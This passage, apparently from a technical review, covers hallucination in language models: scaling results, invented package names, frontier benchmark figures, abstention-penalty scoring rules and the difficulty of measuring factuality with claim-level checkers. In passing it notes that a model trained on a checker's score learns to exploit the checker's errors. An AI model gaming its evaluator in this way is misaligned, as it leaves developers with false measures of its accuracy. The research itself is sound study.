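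The evidence for the exponential shape is thin. Each family supplied only five to eight models, and each curve has three adjustable constants. For OPT and Pythia, both curves usually described the data better than a flat line, and the exponential usually came out ahead of the other. For BLOOM, one or both often failed to beat the flat line. Mahapatra and colleagues also tested how well the curves predicted results for model sizes left out of the fit. The predictions were mostly close, but for OPT on a set of Wikipedia tables, the exponential's average error was in the thousands on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponential still came out ahead in the final comparison there, so a curve can pass these tests and be useless for forecasting.

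### Invented software packages

Software packages allow a cleaner test of falsehood, because a program can check whether a package exists. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public registries. When a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and wait for people to install it.

Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, asked 11 models for code in JavaScript, Python and Rust. They gave each model 91 prompts five times per language and checked every package in the answers against the registry. Their hallucination rate, the share of responses with at least one invented package, ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%.

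Larger models tended to invent fewer packages, with a correlation of −0.54 between model size and the rate of invented packages. The published significance test uses three data points per model, one for each language, which overstates the amount of independent evidence. The trend holds when the languages are averaged, which leaves 11 data points and a correlation of −0.67. It also holds without GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, with a correlation of −0.65.

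The trend disappears, however, inside the one family with two sizes. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an average rate of 15.24%, and the version with 70 billion had a rate of 22.78%. On Python alone, the figures were 5% and 26%. Two other models in the study are variants of the 70-billion-parameter Llama with different further training. Dracarys, from Abacus.AI, had a rate of 12.75%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron had 1.76%. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the rate about thirteenfold with no change in size, far more than the difference between the two Llama sizes. (Three of the paper's four authors work at NVIDIA, but the registry check leaves little room for favouritism.)

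The size of the registry also affects the measured rate. The JavaScript registry lists about 3.4 million packages and the Rust registry about 170,000. An invented JavaScript name is therefore more likely to match a real but unrelated package, and the check would miss the hallucination. This may partly explain why rates were lowest for JavaScript.

### Impossible requests and plausible names

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil to 17 open models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters. Some requests asked for something impossible in principle, such as a data store that violates a known theorem about distributed systems. Others named a package, library feature or setting that sounds real but does not exist. The right response was to point out the problem, and a model that did so but wrote the code anyway still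 counted as hallucinating. Across all models, 54% of responses were hallucinations, 31% were refusals, and 15% were sound answers of another kind, such as code that corrected a misspelled name.

A second set of 91 requests looked similar but could be fulfilled. The models refused only once in 1,547 responses to these requests, so those that refused impossible requests were not refusing everything.

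The table gives the share of responses that were hallucinations. The last column is a subset of the one before it.

| Parameters | Models | All requests | Impossible in principle | Plausible invented names | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 7 billion | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

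Larger models hallucinated much less on impossible tasks, but the improvement on invented names was much smaller. The correlation between hallucination rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.71 for impossible tasks and −0.47 for invented names, and the latter could be due to chance (p = 0.059). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, treated every invented JavaScript and Rust package as real. When asked about the nonexistent package dotenv-vault-lite, it gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

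The mathematics of arbitrary facts may explain this. A few theorems, stated in many textbooks, show that a large number of tasks are impossible, so a model that has learned the theorems can reject requests it has never seen. No rule determines which package names people have registered. To know that a plausible name is missing, a model would need something close to the whole list, or a reliable way to tell which names it has seen. The models did best when the flaw was visible in the name. They accepted misspelled versions of real package names 14% of the time, but accepted correctly spelled fictional JavaScript packages 94% of the time.

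The four small models are also older, dating from 2023 or 2024, while the five large ones date from 2025 or 2026, so the table mixes any effect of size with the effect of two years of progress in training. Gemma 4, a 2026 model with 31 billion parameters, hallucinated on 29% of the requests, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 20 times as large.

Dasu and colleagues regard OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as the cleanest test of size, because they share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model did slightly better on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) and no better on invented names (80% against 79%). But both models use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger has 117 billion parameters in total, more than five times the smaller model's 21 billion, but it uses 5.1 billion per token, only 1.4 times the smaller model's 3.6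 billion.

Another pair in the same study, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 32 billion parameters, may be a better test of size, since both models date from 2024 and use all their parameters for every token. From the smaller model to the larger, the hallucination rate fell from 69% to 37%, and refusals rose from 18% to 48%. Because one pair shows no effect of size and the other shows a large one, the study does not establish how much size alone contributes. Hallucination rates also differ widely between models of the same size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which also has 32 billion parameters and reasons at length before answering, hallucinated on 68% of the requests.

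MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was the only large model that did much better on invented names, with a rate of 31%. It also had the lowest overall rate, 23%, but on 28 of the 361 prompts it reached its output limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer.

The wording of a request also mattered. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that asked for an example for internal documentation and on 43–44% of those phrased as a learner's question or a casual one. The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%. A hallucination rate therefore depends partly on the questions, so trends from different benchmarks cannot be joined into one curve.

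### Frontier models on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so comparing these models shows how hallucination has changed over time, not how it depends on scale. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives about two-thirds fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than its predecessor, o4-mini. Crediting scale with this change would be misleading, because the newer model also got slightly fewer questions right, and the whole improvement came from abstaining more often.

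Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model can sometimes identify its limits more easily than a larger one. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can respond that it can't answer a question in the language, whereas one with a little ability has to estimate whether it has enough. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes the most current figures. The first version of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. Only three of the 36 models first tested scored above 0, which is the score a model would get by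 always abstaining.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy to date, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 did not correctly answer 43 of every 100 questions, and it gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or about 37. Its index of 20 on the *AA-Omniscience* results page confirms this, since 57 correct answers minus 37 wrong ones is 20.

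The same calculation gives the number of wrong answers for other models. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its rows can't be compared with the others.

| Model | Version | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 64% |
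| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 1 | 46 | 20 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55 | 22 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57 | 37 | 86% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it rose from 81% to 86%, while wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 per 100 questions. The newer model answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to guess on, but it guessed on a slightly larger share of those.

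Secondary accounts have confused the two denominators. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 false answers for every correct one, but the correct calculation is 37 divided by 57, or 0.65. It also gives Claude Opus 4.7 an accuracy of about 57%, but the model's index of 26 and hallucination rate of 36% imply an accuracy of about 46%.

When Artificial Analysis announced *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, it reported that larger open models tended to be more accurate but were not always more reliable. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored better on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. The company could only speculate about closed models, but suggested that Grok 4 was highly accurate because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at three trillion parameters.

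Later results fit this separation. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has a better net score, 54 against 46, because it gives fewer wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so low rates are possible in current frontier models. These figures do not show whether Google achieved this through post-training, scale or something else.

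These percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users. The benchmark's makers tested candidate questions on leading models and kept a set that those models found hard, so easy questions are under-represented. They also tested the models without the search tools that many chatbots now have. A model that can search needs to recall less, although knowledge still helps it decide what to search for. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model that knows little about software is asked about "MCP". It may search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means the Model Context Protocol, and then answer the wrong question.

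### From compute to loss to task accuracy

If the loss is predictable and is linked to performance on a task, the performance should be predictable too. Developers can forecast a planned model's score in two steps:

1. Train a series of smaller models and fit a curve from compute to loss. Measuring the loss on the correct answers to the task's own questions, instead of on general text, avoids the dilution of facts among ordinary words.
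2. Fit a second curve, from that loss to accuracy. A common choice is an S-shape: accuracy = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀))), where a is the score from guessing, b is the highest score attainable, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness.

The first curve predicts the large model's loss, and the second converts that loss into a score. For a four-option test, take a = 25%, b = 95%, k = 6 and L₀ = 1 nat. Models with losses of 3.1 and 2.1 nats then both score 25%, to the nearest percentage point. A loss of 1.2 gives 41%, a loss of 1.0 gives 60%, and a loss of 0.8 gives 79%. A curve of this kind would therefore produce the flat accuracy that Marín observed, even though its ceiling is 95%. But if every small model scores at chance, the data contain almost no information about L₀ or k, so the forecast for a larger model is a guess.

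On a test that requires an answer to every question, a forecast of accuracy is also a forecast of the error rate. If models may abstain, forecasting the error rate takes a third curve, for how often a model will attempt questions it cannot answer. Even an exact forecast of GPT-5.5's 57% accuracy would have shown only that it would give between 0 and 43 wrong answers per 100 questions. It gave 37, but would have given about 15 if, on the questions it didn't get right, it had abstained as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did. How often a model abstains on such questions depends heavily on post-training, which the first curve leaves out.

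The closest attempts to forecast hallucination have used variables such as model size, without fitting how hallucination rate depends on loss. Zhang and colleagues predicted how often common facts would displace rare ones, to within about 8%, from the facts' popularity, the text's length and the model's size. Mahapatra and colleagues predicted inconsistency directly from parameter count.

Krishna and colleagues suggest using a model's score on HumanEval, a test of programming skill, to estimate how often it will invent packages. The correlation between the two was −0.79, stronger than the correlation between package invention and model size. If developers can forecast the HumanEval score from the loss, they could also roughly forecast this kind of hallucination. But this method fails for models with similar skill and different post-training. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.5% on HumanEval and Nemotron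 83.5%, yet Llama invented packages in 22.78% of its responses and Nemotron in 1.76%.

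## What a loss that counts hallucinations has to contain

A training objective can reduce false statements directly only if its value changes when the model makes more or fewer of them. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, as the birthday example showed. An objective that does needs the model's own answers, a label marking each one as right or wrong, a score for abstaining that falls between the scores for right and wrong answers, and a reward for answering at all. It also needs a way to adjust the model's parameters based on scores for sampled text.

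### The model's own answers, each with a truth label

Suppose a developer labelled every sentence of the training text as true or false and trained the model to give the false ones less probability. This would discourage written myths but have no effect on falsehoods that nobody has written down, such as the 364 wrong dates in the birthday example. To penalise those, the developer has to label the model's own answers. These must come from the current version of the model, because training changes which errors it makes.

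*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a corpus that mixes poems by four-year-olds with articles from the *Annals of Mathematics*. A model may learn the style of the articles without learning to write valid proofs. The corpus contains only genuine articles, so nothing in it marks the model's articles as wrong.

The label matters because true examples alone are seldom enough to tell true statements from false ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in an abstract setting, that a detector that learns only from true statements typically cannot recognise hallucinations. If the detector also learns from statements labelled false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of candidate languages, where a language is a set of true statements. The paper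 leaves open how many false examples a detector needs and whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

Truth labels are unnecessary if the text contains no falsehoods and one of the available models matches its distribution exactly. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) show in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* that, in this favourable case, choosing the model with the lowest cross-entropy on a large enough sample keeps the hallucination rate below any chosen level ε with high probability. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of available models, divided by ε. Each additional person multiplies the possible sets of birthdays by 365, so the sample has to grow with the number of people, as it did in the guarantee by Wu and colleagues.

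### A score for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers

OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in Nature. The simplest score with this ranking gives a number s to each answer y to a prompt x:

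- s = 1 if y answers x correctly
- s = 0 if y is an abstention
- s = −L if y is wrong, where L is the error penalty

The objective J is the average of s over prompts x and over answers y that the model writes in reply. Training tries to raise J, so −J is the loss. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions,

J = accuracy − L × hallucination rate

If L is zero, J is plain accuracy, and a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply that does not help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or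 6.

If L is positive but a right answer earns nothing, the highest possible average score is 0, and a model can reach it by abstaining every time. Rewarding any true statement does not solve the problem, because the model could reply "Paris is in France" to every question. The reward has to be for correctly answering the question.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose the model's best answer has a probability c of being right. Giving it earns 1 with probability c and −L with probability 1 − c, so the expected score is c − L(1 − c). Abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if

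c > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. To set a threshold t, a developer chooses L = t/(1 − t). (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 of them and a 20% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers them all, it will on average get 57 + 8 = 65 right and 35 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 harder ones, it will on average get 57 right and 3 wrong. The table gives the total score of each policy.

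| Penalty L | Answer only above | Answers all 100 | Abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | −250 | 30 |

At L = 3, abstaining on the hard questions raises the score from −40 to 48, although accuracy drops from 65% to 57%. Abstaining on them scores higher than answering at any penalty above 0.25, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. Above L = 19, the threshold passes 95% and the model scores highest by never answering, so too large a penalty has the same effect as leaving out the reward for answering.

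The score of 48 also depends on the model being able to tell the two groups apart. If it cannot, its best estimate of its chance of getting any question right is 65%. This is below the 75% threshold, so it does best at L = 3 by abstaining throughout and scoring 0. Learning more facts also raises the score. If the model's chance on ten of the hard questions rose from 20% to 95%, answering them would add 8 points. The training questions must include some that the model cannot answer, because with only the 60 easy ones it would never gain by abstaining.

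### Getting a gradient through sampled text

Training uses the gradient, the slope of the objective with respect to the parameters, to adjust each parameter in the direction that improves the objective. The gradient of cross-entropy can be calculated directly because the loss is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, but the score of a sampled answer is not a smooth function of them. If the model writes "7 March" and the checker returns −3, a slight change to a parameter alters the chance of writing "7 March" again but leaves the score of those words at −3.

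The policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, gets around this by working with that chance. For one prompt, J is the sum over all possible answers of q(y) × s(y), where q(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The scores do not depend on the parameters, so the slope of J is the sum of s(y) times the slope of q(y). The slope of q(y) equals q(y) times the slope of log q(y), which turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers:

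slope of J = average of [ s(y) × slope of log q(y) ]

A training program samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable, in proportion to the score. It needs only the scores, so the checker can be a database, another program or a person. Developers usually subtract the average score from each score first, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

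The model that has not learned a date of birth abstains half the time, as its training text does. At L = 1, its average score is about −0.5. An abstention scores 0, which is above that average, so this objective makes the model abstain more. Cross-entropy would leave the abstention rate unchanged, because that rate already matches the text.

The method is much worse at teaching the date. The model writes the correct date only once in 730 replies, so about 87% of batches of 100 replies contain no correct date for the program to reinforce. This kind of score is therefore better for teaching a model when to answer than for teaching it new facts, and it complements pretraining instead of replacing it.

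### Scoring a stated confidence

A model can also give an answer along with a probability that the answer is right. The objective should then use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the stated probability equals the true one.

The best-known example is the Brier score, (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is

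(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on c, and the first is smallest at c = p. The plain difference between c and o, without the square, looks similar but is not proper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the two rules give these expected scores:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

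Under the plain difference, the model does best by claiming to be certain.

Cross-entropy is itself a proper scoring rule. Rittler and Chaudhuri cite a classic result that it is the only strictly proper one among losses that depend solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. So pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, but of what a person would write next. The Brier score here applies instead to whether the model's answer is right.

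A proper score for confidence still does not count hallucinations, because a model that always answers wrongly and always states a confidence of 0% gets a perfect Brier score. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration error, which the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam reports alongside accuracy. One way to reward accuracy as well as honest confidence is to give 1 for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p², which is 0.90 when p is 95% and 0.04 when p is 20%.

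This combined score is related to the error penalty. A test can replace the scores 1, 0 and −L with 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, where t = L/(1 + L). For L = 3 these are 1, 0.75 and 0. This changes only the scale and the zero point, so the best strategy is the same. If t varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t, its average score is ½ × (1 + o − (c − o)²), which is half the combined score plus a constant. Rewarding correctness minus the Brier score therefore amounts to testing the model at every threshold with equal weight.

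If an abstention earns 0, the combined score never favors abstaining, because p² is never negative. The model would therefore produce many false statements with low confidence attached. Kalai and colleagues say that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who ignore the low confidence.

### Why the penalty belongs in the prompt

The right value of L depends on how much harm an error would do. Inventing a meaning for an obscure acronym usually does little harm, but overestimating how many people a lift can carry could injure someone. The harm can also differ for the same question. In the MIT lecture notes, Kalai and colleagues point out that a wrong birthday is often harmless, but not when a hospital uses it to make sure a patient gets the correct treatment.

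In 2026, Anthropic reported a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the case L = 1, and Artificial Analysis uses the same formula for its Omniscience Index. The formula encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% confident. That threshold is too low for the lift and may be too high for a quiz.

The choice of L can also decide which of two models ranks higher. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. (These figures differ somewhat from those OpenAI published in 2025.) At L = 0, o4-mini ranks higher. At L = 1, GPT-5-mini does, with −4.8 per 100 questions against −56.2 for o4-mini. The order changes at a penalty of about 0.08.

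Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For L = 1, the prompt would add that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. The 2025 preprint lists India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as human exams that used this approach. Candidates knew the penalty for a wrong answer and could decide when to guess.

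If the prompt states the penalty, one model can be the best at every value of L by answering exactly the questions on which its confidence exceeds the threshold. If the penalty is not stated, a model tuned for one penalty answers too often or too seldom for another, so no single model is best in general unless it is always correct. GPT-5-mini was able to adjust to a stated penalty. With a prompt stating that errors carried no penalty, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

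The 2025 preprint calls the desired skill behavioural calibration. An examiner can test it without asking the model for a probability, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. But, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold. When a prompt mentions no penalty, even a model that follows written penalties perfectly would have to judge how serious an error would be.

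### Four models with and without a stated rubric

In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The instructions for the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, name GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it said "I don't know".

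Each cell in the table shows the model's score per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. "Unstated" means the prompt contained only the question.

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
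| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the rubric isn't stated, the answers are the same at both penalties, so the difference between the first two columns gives the number of wrong answers. The check cut wrong answers per 100 from 28 to 9 for Gemini, from 44 to 14 for GPT-5, from 47 to 15 for Grok and from 30 to 20 for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rubric was stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9.

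The result at L = 0 does not show that the original check can reduce hallucination without losing accuracy. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points shows that a second attempt helps a little.

The second column also shows that the check already improves the score at L = 1 when the prompt contains no scoring information, so the penalty alone is enough to favour the check. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust its own behaviour. Without the check, the models gained between 3 and 20 points at L = 1 when the prompt included the rubric. For Grok and Claude, this worked about as well as adding the check without the rubric.

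Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by never answering. This is evidence of overconfidence, since a model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed the rule would not be expected to score below zero. The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, so it cannot show what would happen if developers trained a model on such a score.

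### Learning with a validity oracle

The objective can also include truth as a constraint. Hanneke and colleagues look for the model with the lowest loss on training text among those that almost never produce anything invalid. The learner has a sample of valid text and access to a validity oracle, meaning anything that can determine whether an output is invalid. The loss on the text is already lower for models whose output resembles what people write, so this method needs no separate reward for answering. They cap the loss on any single text so that a model can give an odd example zero probability without an infinite penalty.

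Their first, negative result is that a learner that has to choose from a fixed family of models may need an impractical number of queries to the oracle. Suppose each model outputs 0 half the time and its own unique nonzero number the other half. The training text contains only zeros, and just one of the nonzero numbers is valid. With a billion models, the learner would need about half a billion queries on average to find the valid number.

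The difficulty goes away if the learner may build a model outside the family, which in this example could simply write 0 every time. Hanneke and colleagues give a general procedure:

1. Find the model in the family with the lowest loss on the text, among those that give no probability to any output already known to be invalid.
2. Let it write a batch of outputs, and ask the oracle about each one.
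3. If none is invalid, keep the model. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and go back to step 1.
4. If no model passes within a set number of rounds, take the model from a random round. Keep its output if a model from a later round could also have written it, and otherwise substitute a safe output.

Later models have had to avoid more of the known errors, so an output that one of them could also generate is unlikely to be invalid. The safe output can be any valid text, such as an abstention.

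The number of queries is at most a constant times M² log|Q| / (ε₁² ε₂), where M is the cap on the loss, |Q| is the number of models in the family, ε₁ is the tolerated excess over the best valid model's loss, and ε₂ is the tolerated share of invalid outputs. Halving the tolerated share doubles the bound. The procedure is efficient in theory but may not be practical. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, a cap of 10 nats, a tolerated excess of 0.1 nats and 1% invalid outputs, the bound is about 10¹⁶ queries, ignoring the constant. This is the worst case, and a real system might need far fewer. The procedure also assumes that step 1 finds the best model exactly, whereas neural network training only approximates it.

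The task is easier when the rule separating valid from invalid outputs is simple. Rittler and Chaudhuri show that if this rule has VC dimension D, a number of queries roughly proportional to D/ε₂ often suffices. That helps with rules such as the syntax of a programming language, but much less with facts such as people's birthdays, which are unrelated to one another.

### Whether the reward requires knowing the answers

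One objection is that anyone who can label every answer as true or false already knows the answers and does not need the model. This objection is strongest for arbitrary facts. A user who can check any birthday against a register can also look it up there, and would do better to do that than to ask the model.

But a developer needs labels only for the training questions. With a register of 10,000 birthdays, the developer can reward the model for giving the dates it gets right and abstaining on the others, then hope that it also abstains when asked about people outside the register. The model doesn't have to learn those people's birthdays for this to work, but it does have to keep abstaining when its answer is uncertain. Whether it will has to be tested, because the form of the objective doesn't determine it.

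For many other outputs, checking is easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Hanneke and colleagues suggest using the compiler for LaTeX, a typesetting language, as an oracle for mathematical formulas, because it rejects formulas with mismatched braces even though it cannot write formulas itself. They also quote text generated by a neural network trained on Wikipedia. The text includes a link to a page called "Vatican Oriolean Diet", and they could not tell by reading whether the page existed, but anyone can look it up. These examples are consistent with the Is-It-Valid theorem, which implies that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

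Abstaining can also be easier than knowing, as in the earlier example of the model that knows no Māori. The consistency check partly supports this, because it reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds without using reference answers. However, it also removed 7 right answers per 100 questions and left 14 wrong ones. Wrong answers can pass the check because agreement between two answers is only a sign of confidence, and a model can repeat a mistake.

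The reply is therefore strong for code, calculations and facts that are easy to look up, but weak for claims that are as hard to check as to establish, such as the cause of a historical event on which the sources conflict. A developer can still label answers about such claims, but some labels will be wrong, and training will then reward answers that the checker accepts even when they are false.

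## Why hallucination is hard to measure during training

A program can check a birthday by comparing one date with a register, but a paragraph has no single reference answer. A checker has to split the paragraph into claims, decide which of them can be true or false, find evidence, label each claim and combine the labels into a hallucination rate. Reasonable choices at each step can change the rate for the same text severalfold. If a model is trained on that rate, it also learns to exploit the checker's errors.

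### From a paragraph to a rate

Most current checkers follow FActScore (2023). As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, FActScore splits a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and divides the number of supported statements by the total. It assumes that whether the source supports a statement is never debatable, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. SAFE and VeriScore (both 2024) use web search instead of a fixed source.

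Suppose a model writes that the actor Liam Neeson comes from Northern Ireland, that he first became known in the mid-1990s for starring in Steven Spielberg's *Schindler's List*, and that he is one of the finest actors of his generation. The film came out in 1993, so a strict checker would reject "mid-1990s".

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses a version of the middle sentence to compare ways of splitting text into claims. If the checker keeps the sentence whole, it counts as one false claim. One method splits it into six claims, two of which are false because they mention the mid-1990s. Another splits it into eight, including the claim that *Schindler's List* is a film, and only one is false.

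Short claims can also lose their context. For example, "He gained recognition" does not identify who "he" is. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very small nor very large claims are ideal. On biographies by 12 language models, Wanner and colleagues found that 33.0% of claims had support when the checker saw them in isolation, compared with 61.5% when the researchers rewrote each sentence to stand alone, split it into claims, and showed the checker the rewritten sentence as context.

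The remark about the finest actors is an opinion, so one checker may drop it while another counts it as unsupported. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared three splitting methods on 300 medical answers that a language model had rewritten from doctors' replies. FActScore's method extracted 28.6 claims per answer and VeriScore's only 3.9, because VeriScore keeps only claims it classes as verifiable. In a close reading of three answers, annotators judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims fit to check, compared with 9 of VeriScore's 10. But VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers, although nearly all of them contained medical information.

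The researchers then checked the claims against what each of two language models had memorised, the doctor's original reply, and a library of medical texts. The table gives the share of claims that passed each check.

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | GPT-4o's memory | OpenBioLLM's memory | Doctor's reply | Medical library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
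| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

The share of rejected claims therefore ranges from 5% to 68% for the same set of answers. These averages leave out answers in which a method found no claims. With the library, true claims were rejected mainly because the search found no relevant passage. The team removed *Wikipedia* because searching it sometimes returned the plots of medical dramas.

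*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) also finds that the available documents matter more than the method of searching them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 31 percentage points when the evidence was harder to find, and no search procedure made up for this drop.

The checker has to decide how strict to be when labelling, such as whether 1993 counts as the mid-1990s. It then has to combine its labels. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two rules for a claim with several parts. Either the claim takes the label that most of its parts have, in which case the sentence about Neeson passes, or one refuted part refutes the whole claim, in which case the sentence fails.

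The measured hallucination rate also depends on how claims are counted. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Annotators found support for 929 claims, evidence against 250, and too little information to judge 559. The other 175 were opinions or other statements that are neither true nor false. The refuted claims make up 13% of all claims, but 21% of those that were either supported or refuted. A checker that treats every unsupported claim as a hallucination would report a rate of 47% among claims that can be true or false. The rate is higher still when whole answers are counted. If 13% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 11 claims, about the average here, has a 79% chance of containing at least one false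 claim.

### Six kinds of metric on the same answers

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether different measures of hallucination agree with people and with one another. They compared six kinds:

- overlap between the words of the answer and those of a reference or source
- similarity in meaning, including K-BERTScore, which compares the answer with the source
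- UniEval, a trained evaluator with separate scores for consistency and groundedness
- Q², which turns the answer into questions and checks whether the source gives the same replies
- classifiers of unsupported answers, namely Critic, which its developers trained on dialogues, and a GPT-4 judge (the model was gpt-4o-mini)
- a combination of five of these metrics

Two of the four datasets, Begin and HaluEval, came with labelled answers. Begin has three parts, all dialogues based on a given text, and the team used the dialogue and question sets from HaluEval. In both datasets, a hallucination is mainly a statement that the given source does not support. For Begin, the judge was instructed to count an answer as hallucinated if it agreed with the source but added something to it, even if the addition was true.

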